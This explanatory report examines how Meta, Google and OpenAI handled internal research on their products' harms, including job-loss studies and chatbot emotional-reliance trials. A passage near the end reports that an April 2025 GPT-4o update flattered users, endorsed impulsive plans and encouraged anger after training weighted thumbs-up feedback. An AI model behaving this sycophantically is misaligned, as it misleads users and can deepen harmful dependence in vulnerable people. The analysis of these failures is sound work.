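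These two explanations may be the same. People in a deactivation study know they have left Facebook. If they have read for years that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation study, including those by academics. Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports a small improvement in well-being along with the study's limitations. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, run its study for longer or measured something less subjective, such as sleep. Instead it stopped after an unwelcome result, which looks bad even if its criticism of the method is sound.

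The school districts' lawyers make a more serious allegation. According to Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, they say Meta told Congress that it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That could be strictly true, since a study of a week away from Facebook does not measure how Instagram affects a 14-year-old girl, but a candid answer would still have mentioned the study.

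### Why a company may prefer not to look

Internal studies are useful to people who sue the company. In a negligence case, lawyers try to show that the company knew, or should have known, about a danger and did too little. In a deception case, they compare what executives told the public with what staff had told the executives. Bansal (2026) reported in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that when four states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026, the wider litigation included the claim that Meta had designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what it knew from its own researchers.

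In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August Meta settled the claims of 47 states, ending the Oakland trial, by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) put the August settlements at up to $18 billion. On 30 October lawyers announced that Meta had settled with another teenager as her trial was starting. Thousands of suits by families, school districts and local governments against social media companies were still pending.

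A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer for the company not to study its product's harms. If the company never measures how the product affects teenagers, it has no damaging findings to hand over or for a researcher to leak. The product may be just as harmful, but the harm is harder to prove.

The most direct evidence that this happens comes from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who answered questions from the Senate in 2025. Sattizahn (2025) wrote that Meta's lawyers had told him some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for the company to have the knowledge, and that others had to change to collect "less incriminating data". With rare exceptions, he said, lawyers reviewed and edited every report he published within Meta after Haugen's disclosures. This is one man's testimony about his own projects, and he had fallen out with the company.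 In response to accounts like his, Meta has said that it approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in his division since 2022. Both statements could be accurate, because a company can approve many studies after removing the questions most likely to produce damaging answers.

In September 2021, during the uproar over the leak, Zuckerberg emailed senior managers to ask whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms to its users, according to Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*. He remarked that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of" this, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reported. Managers discussed outsourcing sensitive studies, disbanding some teams, or bringing the work under central control, and favoured the last option, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg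 Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research. The emails appear to concern leaks and bad publicity at least as much as lawsuits, though leaks and bad publicity tend to lead to lawsuits.

Lawyers can also let research continue but make it harder for outsiders to obtain. American law generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, so staff may send sensitive findings through the legal department to try to keep them out of court. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the federal judge who approved the August settlement had raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege.

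Some of the evidence weakens the claim that legal risk stops companies from studying harms. Meta called off Mercury in 2020, before Haugen's leak and most of these lawsuits, so fear of bad publicity or a real dislike of the method explains that decision better. Ignorance is also a poor defence where a company can be liable for what it should have known. The Los Angeles jury found against YouTube, which had suffered no leak comparable to Haugen's. Meta also evidently kept doing some research, since its lawyers were editing it. Legal risk probably affects which questions a company studies and who sees the results more than whether it employs researchers at all. Its effect is very difficult to measure, because a study that a lawyer stopped in a meeting leaves little record.

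### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that caused the trouble at Google, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed published work on large language models and asked whether the models had become too big. The paper contained no company secrets. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Fortune (2020) noted that Google was already using a large language model in its search engine.

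"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" criticized large language models partly for their carbon emissions. It cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It argued that people in the Maldives or Sudan would bear the effects of a warming climate while companies built the largest models mainly for English speakers.

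The authors also argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of what people think. OpenAI had gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, a discussion site whose American users were 67% men. Filters could make the sample worse. One common filter dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, which removed some pages written by and for gay people along with the pornography. The authors proposed that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

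Their best-known argument is that language models produce fluent text without understanding it. A model learns which words tend to follow which, and the authors described it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They called it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). People readily assume that somebody means what a fluent text says. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The authors also warned that extremists could use such models to fill message boards with apparent supporters.

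The paper's argument about understanding has held up worst, since later models trained on the same basic principle can do much that the parrot comparison gave no reason to expect. Its warning about people trusting fluent text too much has held up much better, and it applies directly to emotional dependence on chatbots. Google's reviewers didn't know in 2020 how either argument would hold up, and the company's stated objections were more ordinary.

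Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, set out Google's objections to the paper in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said a later review found that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant research. It discussed the environmental impact of large models but not newer work on making them more efficient, he wrote, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent ways to reduce it.

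Gebru described the process differently in an email that Platformer also printed. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before it was written, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. At a meeting arranged at a few hours' notice, a senior manager told her to retract it by 27 November. Her own manager was allowed only to read her the criticisms from a confidential document, and nobody would tell her who had written them.

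Bender answered the scholarly objections. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references and that it did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias but argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. Bender said she was very open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review".

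Dean may have been right that the paper overstated the energy problem. Google researchers, including Dean, later published a paper, covered by VentureBeat, arguing that estimates like the one cited in the earlier paper were much too high. Publishing a response is the normal way to settle such a question, and Google could have done that in November 2020. A missing reference is a reason to ask for a revision, but it hardly explains an order to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

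Both sides agree on most of what happened next. Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed it and what they had said. If Google refused, she would agree a leaving date. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, complaining that Google silenced marginalised people and advising colleagues to seek pressure from outside. In early December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited her email to the list as behaviour unfit for a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her, as The Next Web reported. She had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and cut off her account while she was on holiday. More than 1,400 Google staff signed a letter of protest.

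Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been using a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Her case is therefore weaker evidence than Gebru's that Google punished researchers for their research, though it grew out of the same dispute.

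### From one paper to a general policy

The dispute over the language-model paper came as Google was tightening its rules on research more widely. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as facial analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, reviewers had asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said this did not mean hiding from real challenges.

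Google DeepMind, which became the company's main AI lab in 2023, has since made publication harder for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the rules, which included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. One researcher said they could not imagine the lab now releasing Google's transformer paper, which its rivals had built on.

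A company has every right to protect a valuable invention, and most of these restrictions have nothing to do with social risk. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the lab also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse than others. The researchers said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so embarrassment to Google cannot be the whole explanation. An approval system built to guard secrets can just as easily stop bad news, and outsiders can't tell the difference because no paper is published in either case.

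### How far each company's control reached

Google could not stop "Stochastic Parrots" because it drew on public sources and some of its authors did not work for Google. Bender had tenure at a university, and a conference accepted the paper. It appeared in March 2021 under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with a note that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names. The dispute made the paper famous. Google had much more power over its own staff. Within three months it had lost both leaders of its ethical AI team, and Bender feared a "chilling effect" on what other company researchers would dare to write.

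Facebook had far more control over its findings than Google did, because its staff wrote the studies for colleagues, using records that only the company held. No outside co-author could publish them. The public learned of the Instagram studies because Haugen broke the company's rules. It learned of Mercury about five years after Meta stopped the project, because a court process had forced the company to hand over its files.

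A lab's study of its users' chatbot conversations resembles the Facebook research much more than the Google paper, because a researcher who leaves can't take the chat logs with her.

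## OpenAI's economists and findings about job loss

OpenAI was publishing research on jobs by March 2023, four months after it released ChatGPT. That month, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of Americans' work language models could speed up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The title is a pun on GPT, which is both the type of model behind ChatGPT and economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, that spreads through most of an economy.

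### How the study scored jobs

The authors used O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They marked a task E1 if the model could do this by itself, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 if even that would not be enough. The human raters were the authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4, then the company's newest model, rated the tasks separately.

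The researchers turned these marks into three scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the middle one also counts E2 tasks at half weight, and the highest counts both in full. Tasks labeled core in the database count twice as much as supplemental ones.

The example below is an online merchant. Emailing customers to confirm their orders is a real task from the database, but the other tasks and all the marks are made up to show the arithmetic.

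| Task | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Email customers to confirm orders | 2 | E1 |
| Write product descriptions | 2 | E1 |
| Work out from sales records what to stock | 2 | E2 |
| Pack and post orders | 2 | E0 |
| Edit product photographs | 1 | E2 |
| Visit suppliers | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 10. The E1 tasks account for 4, so the lowest score is 40%. The E2 tasks account for 3. Adding half of that gives a middle score of 55%, and adding all of it gives the highest score, 70%. Whether more than half of the merchant's work is "exposed", the paper's term for tasks a model could speed up this much, therefore depends on how much one counts the E2 tasks, which require software that nobody has built yet.

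The best-known results use the middle score. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Based on the human raters' judgments, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed ranged from 3% on the lowest score to 49% on the highest. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

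### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

A merchant who can write product descriptions in half the time might list twice as many products, work fewer hours or lay off her assistant. Eloundou and colleagues counted all of these as exposure. They did not try to separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them, and they did not predict how quickly employers would adopt either.

The raters also knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs. They often scored broad activities without seeing the occupation. One such activity, "execute sales", covers both an online merchant's emails and a casino cashier counting out money. The method gave barbers a fairly high score, which the authors found curious. Raters also had trouble scoring tasks that older software could already do. Many shops send order confirmations automatically, so a language model might save the merchant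 in the table no time on that task.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. Chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, because each marked only about 15% of tasks that way. They agreed much more closely on averages for whole occupations. The authors also admitted that most of their analysis fails if jobs don't break down into separate tasks.

The ratings are now dated because the raters were judging models from early 2023. But the study drew wide attention to a possible harm from OpenAI's product, under OpenAI's name, and explained its method so that others could criticize it. It was not especially embarrassing for the company, though, because a claim that language models could affect 80% of workers may frighten the workers, but it also makes the product look important to investors and business customers. Anthropic's later forecasts of large job losses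 can have both effects too.

### The economists get a new boss

Pamela Mishkin, who also co-wrote the study, led OpenAI's economic research team. The team was part of a group called AGI Readiness, which considered whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Miles Brundage, who ran that group, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years.

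In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much." He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He had already told executives most of what he had to say. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, and did not accuse it of hiding findings about jobs.

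Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding AGI Readiness. The economists went to work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. Fortune also noted that chief executive Sam Altman had once rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic downsides of AI, such as job loss. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, had left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarised him as saying the team was "pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy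 arm", a stronger charge. It also said that at least two employees had reportedly quit over the conflict.

WIRED reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a political strategist who had worked for Bill Clinton, Airbnb and Coinbase. Lehane's job is to win over governments and the public, and his priorities would naturally affect which studies seemed worth the team's time. The reporting line doesn't prove that anyone changed a result.

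OpenAI openly described the team's two roles in a job advertisement from August 2025, a month before Cunningham left. It said the economists' mission was to produce rigorous insights that would help shape the company's strategy and "the global conversation around AI and economic growth". A scrupulous researcher could fill both roles for years without difficulty, until a result came along that would take the conversation in a direction the company disliked.

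Four consistent accounts deserve some weight, and Cunningham's message is stronger evidence because he wrote it for people who knew the work. But WIRED did not identify a specific finding that OpenAI had kept from being published. Readers can't tell whether the team had finished studies that were never released or had learned not to propose such studies.

### OpenAI's answer

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the team carries out rigorous analysis to help the company, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how it is affecting the economy, including where benefits are emerging and where disruption might follow. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. The statement did not address whether the company had held anything back.

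Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, responded more fully in a memo to staff after Cunningham left. He wrote that he was not against discussing hard subjects, but that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems. He argued that the company is more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, and that people therefore expect it to take responsibility for the results.

Most critics of OpenAI would agree with Kwon that a company whose product may put people out of work should do more than write papers about it. But this is an argument for publishing the finding and then doing more. To justify holding a finding back, Kwon would also need to show that releasing it before a remedy was ready would do harm.

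Delaying publication is sometimes justified. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the manufacturer time to fix it before announcing it, because criminals could use the information. Nobody can exploit a finding about job loss in the same way. But a weak result published under OpenAI's name might panic students into abandoning a sound career. That risk is a good reason to check the result carefully and state its limits, and it could justify a delay of some weeks.

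OpenAI also can't build most of the remedies for job loss. Governments run unemployment insurance and much of the retraining, and workers decide when to look for another trade. Both need early warning, since a training programme can take years to set up. If OpenAI waited to publish its findings until it had a solution, the people best placed to find one would learn of the problem late. The company could also wait indefinitely, because it would decide whether a solution was good enough.

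Kwon's argument is stronger as a reason for choosing different studies. A team with limited time might reasonably test a retraining scheme instead of estimating exposure again. But a company that consistently chose to study solutions could end up with very little research on the size of the problem, even if it never suppressed a result.

### What the economists have published

Three of the team's publications from 2025 give WIRED's sources some support, because none was a study of who might lose work. In September the team published a study of how people use ChatGPT, which Cunningham co-wrote. *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2025), a policy paper issued the same month, recommended, among other things, that people stay in control of critical decisions at work. By December the team had reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo.

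In 2026 the team did publish one. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by their prospects in the near term:

- 18% of jobs are at relatively high risk of automation.
- 24% will "reorganize", and employment in them may fall.
- 12% could grow because of AI.
- 46% are likely to see less immediate change.

The first two groups total about 62 million jobs. Richmond also found that people used ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk occupations as for work in occupations facing less immediate pressure. An advocacy arm free to choose what it published would probably not have published those figures.

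Richmond mainly argues that exposure alone is too blunt a measure. Court reporters are among the most exposed workers on some measures, but most American jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. Richmond therefore also considered whether a job needs a human, and how much more of its output customers would buy if the price fell.

The same AI technology can reduce or increase the number of jobs in an occupation, depending on how much more of the work customers buy when its price falls. Suppose AI lets each worker do 25% more, and the price of the work falls by a fifth. If customers then buy 10% more, the occupation needs 12% fewer workers, because 1.10 divided by 1.25 is 0.88. If they buy 30% more, it needs 4% more workers.

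For most occupations, nobody has measured how customers would respond to lower prices, so Richmond used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to estimate it. Richmond also used the model to judge which jobs need a human being, so OpenAI's product supplied two of the three main judgements about which jobs it threatens. Richmond calls the demand estimates rough and says they largely agree with published research. For teachers, though, the model's estimate was that a 10% fall in price would raise demand by 3% to 4.5%, while the Wisconsin study Richmond cites implies about 7%. A gap of that size could move some occupations from one group to another.

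The label "jobs that will reorganize" also softened the result, since employment in that group may decline. Richmond stated twice that the categories were not forecasts, but news reports then treated them as good news. Morningstar wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk and that, among those, reorganisation or expansion was more likely than outright losses. Richmond had said this about many highly exposed jobs in general, not about the 18%, which are the jobs where neither a need for people nor rising demand seems likely to protect workers.

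Something similar happened with a European version, *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*, which OpenAI presented in June 2026. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *OpenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026), relayed a Politico report that about 14% of EU jobs had relatively high potential for automation, 12% could grow and 47% would see no direct change soon. The article didn't mention the group that will reorganise, which would be the remaining 27% or so.

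These two reports cover harms and benefits together. Most of the team's other work in 2026 concerns benefits or describes how people use AI. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examined people who use AI for tasks outside their own occupation, and suggested that their jobs might broaden. This may help a marketing manager who starts making her own graphics but hurt the designer she used to pay. The team has also studied entrepreneurship, how firms adopt AI, and the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, which outside economists can match with their own employment figures.

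None of these publications is mainly about harm, though the economists list layoffs among their subjects in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*. They call themselves "a small team within an AI lab" there. On its website, OpenAI files the American, European and September 2026 reports under "Global Affairs", and only the October data release under "Research". This split fits WIRED's account of whom the team answers to, though it may just reflect the readers OpenAI had in mind.

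On this record, the allegation looks stronger for 2025 than for 2026. The change may be a response to the criticism, or Richmond's study may have been under way all along. A list of publications can't show how many other studies the team began or what reviewers removed from drafts. The list would be the same length whether the team finished seven studies and published them all or finished twelve and shelved five.

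### Evidence from outside the company

OpenAI may also have had less bad news to hide than the word "suppression" suggests. Platformer reported that the Yale Budget Lab, a non-partisan research centre, said in June 2026 that measures of AI use showed "no connection to changes in employment or unemployment". According to 杨's *AI会带来失业？*, Chatterji told a European Central Bank forum that summer that the feared mass job losses had not happened and that software jobs had not declined as many people had predicted. His remarks fit the evidence on total employment.

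The dispute is mostly about young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found no widespread displacement, but reported that the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs had widened to 19%. Its economists used records from ADP, a large payroll company. The cause remains uncertain. A policy brief from SIEPR, another Stanford institute, called the timing somewhat surprising, because the decline began in 2022, when AI models could do very little.

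Payroll records are much better than chat logs for studying job loss. OpenAI can see that people use ChatGPT to write invoices, but Richmond notes that the company neither observes nor infers what its users do for a living. If a bookkeeper lost her job to AI and stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI would see only that a user had left. The argument that social-risk research must happen inside a lab because the lab has the data is therefore weaker for job loss than for emotional dependence. OpenAI's records are still useful for learning which tasks people hand over to AI.

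Cunningham went to METR, the evaluation group that had helped develop labs' safety policies. In 2026 he published work on measuring the abilities of AI agents, whether AI has sped up discoveries, and the economics of recursive self-improvement. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* describes work in which he and a colleague argue that people overestimate AI's effect on productivity. That conclusion is awkward for OpenAI, which advertises the minutes its product saves, but it doesn't show what happened to his research there. His published work at METR covers other subjects, so the public knows of his complaint only through other people's accounts of a private message.

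### Terms for visiting economists

In June 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to study its data through a new programme, the Economic Research Exchange, and listed job displacement among the questions it wanted them to answer. Each project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. Researchers work under a non-disclosure agreement, can see usage data but not conversations, and must share interim findings with OpenAI's team.

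Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but must coordinate publication with OpenAI through an agreed review. According to OpenAI, the review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A reviewer can check the first three fairly objectively. "Appropriate context" could mean adding a missing caveat or surrounding an unwelcome figure with reassurance, and the published terms don't say who decides if the researcher disagrees.

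The programme does have one advantage over in-house research. OpenAI has named the first group, which includes Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley. Most of them have university posts, so they can object if OpenAI blocks a paper without depending on the company for their jobs. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by the end of July 2026, and each was to last between two and twelve months. By the autumn of 2027, outsiders should therefore be able to check which of the named researchers have published and ask the others why they haven't.

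## OpenAI's research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI can see what people confide in ChatGPT, though not whether they have lost a job. It uses the term "emotional reliance" for attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI's first study of emotional reliance grew out of advanced voice mode, a feature demonstrated in May 2024 that let people talk with ChatGPT aloud and hear it sigh and pause for breath. Some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their testing ended, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI safety researchers then worked with a team at the MIT Media Lab, and the two groups published a pair of papers in March 2025.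 They collected their data in the autumn of 2024, after voice mode's release, so the findings came too late to affect the launch.

### What the chat records showed

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, wrote 25 questions about the emotional content of a conversation and had a language model answer them. The model first answered five broad questions, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. If it answered yes to one, it then answered related, narrower questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name like "sweetie". The model made about 36 million of these judgements on more than 3 million conversations, and no staff read the conversations.

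The researchers focused on heavy users of voice mode. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a permanent list. They compared this group with randomly chosen voice users and found more emotional signs of every kind in the heavy users' conversations. But even among about 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. Only about the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

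An average across all users would hide such a small group. If one user in a hundred became badly dependent (a hypothetical rate) and the other 99 didn't change, the average would hardly move.

OpenAI also put a short survey on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 answers. A minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did tended to show more affection towards it in their conversations. The people who answered may not have been typical, since they chose to respond and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

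Most heavy users' conversations did not become more emotional over three months, but a small group's did. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those users' lives had caused the change, because OpenAI's records contain too little information about its users.

### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Participants received a ChatGPT account and $100 for using it at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

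The researchers assigned each person at random to type, to talk with a neutral, professional voice, or to talk with a more emotionally engaging one. They also assigned one of three tasks at random. Some people discussed a personal subject each day, such as a treasured memory, some discussed an impersonal one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

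- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- socialising with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, including distress at being separated from it, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life, from 1 to 5

After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Both estimated changes were about 0.02 points. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the time of year explained both changes.

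Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This surprised the researchers, who had suspected that a lifelike voice would lead to more emotional use. Dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging one. These advantages faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but slightly less dependent.

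The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the month, and reported more problematic use. The link was fairly weak. Time spent chatting had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

The trial also included very little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a night.

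### Why the link with heavy use is not proof of cause

The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or talk to ChatGPT, but participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Random assignment therefore made the typing and talking groups similar at the start, but heavy and light users may already have differed.

Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week. With nobody to talk to in the evenings, she spends longer talking to ChatGPT, and at the end of the month she reports that she is lonelier. She chatted longer because she was lonely, but the data would look the same if the chats had made her lonelier.

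Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. This accounts for people who were already lonely when they joined, but not for someone who became lonely during the study, for example after a break-up in the second week. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly longer, which is some evidence that isolation leads people to chat more. Lonely people could chat more, and the chatting could then keep them at home.

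The same difficulty affects the results for voice. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, and people who typed chatted for 4.35. When researchers compare people who chatted equally long, they are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups. Someone who types for ten minutes a day may be unusually attached to the chatbot, while someone who talks for ten minutes may just find talking easy. The benefit of voice is therefore less certain than if it came from comparing the original random groups.

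A trial could test whether ChatGPT makes people lonely by assigning how long each group uses it, for example 5 minutes a day for one group, 45 for another and no chatbot for a third. Phang and colleagues wrote that they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the study again. The link they found is a good reason to run that trial, but only weak evidence of such an effect.

OpenAI handled publication well. The researchers registered the trial's main questions in advance, reported the unwelcome pattern along with the reassuring one, and released the wording of their automated questions. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis of 3 million private conversations. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* called the findings a warning to companies that build chatbots to maximise engagement.

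Fang and colleagues also suggested a remedy worth testing, in which a chatbot would become more distant as a person used it more and encourage her to spend time with other people. A month later, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that did nearly the opposite.

### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

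In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed its training signals and its tests. In reinforcement learning, several signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

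For example, suppose an honest answer about the cafe scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63, if the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, if it makes up 40%.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's earlier, shorter explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but emotional reliance can take months to develop.

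None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its guidelines for models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Results looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B test, which compared users given the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it went ahead with the release because users had responded well, and that this was the wrong call. It also wrote that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its pre-release checks.

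Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried this version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The daily return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Members of the Model Behavior team, which looks after the chatbot's tone, warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The company gave more weight to the performance figures than to these warnings.

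In its account, OpenAI says that A/B tests track "usage patterns", but it doesn't mention the return rate in explaining the decision. A company spokeswoman told the Times that OpenAI watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Returning often does show that, but people also return to something they have become dependent on. The employees, who spoke anonymously, agree with OpenAI on the central point, that good figures from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

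The research on emotional reliance was therefore available before this decision but played no part in it. Withdrawing the update didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned most users to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman described as too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, and the reporters can't say how many. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

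### The October 2025 estimates

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily and challenged delusions more. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) then announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. Another update followed on 3 October.

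Later that month, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives these totals:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
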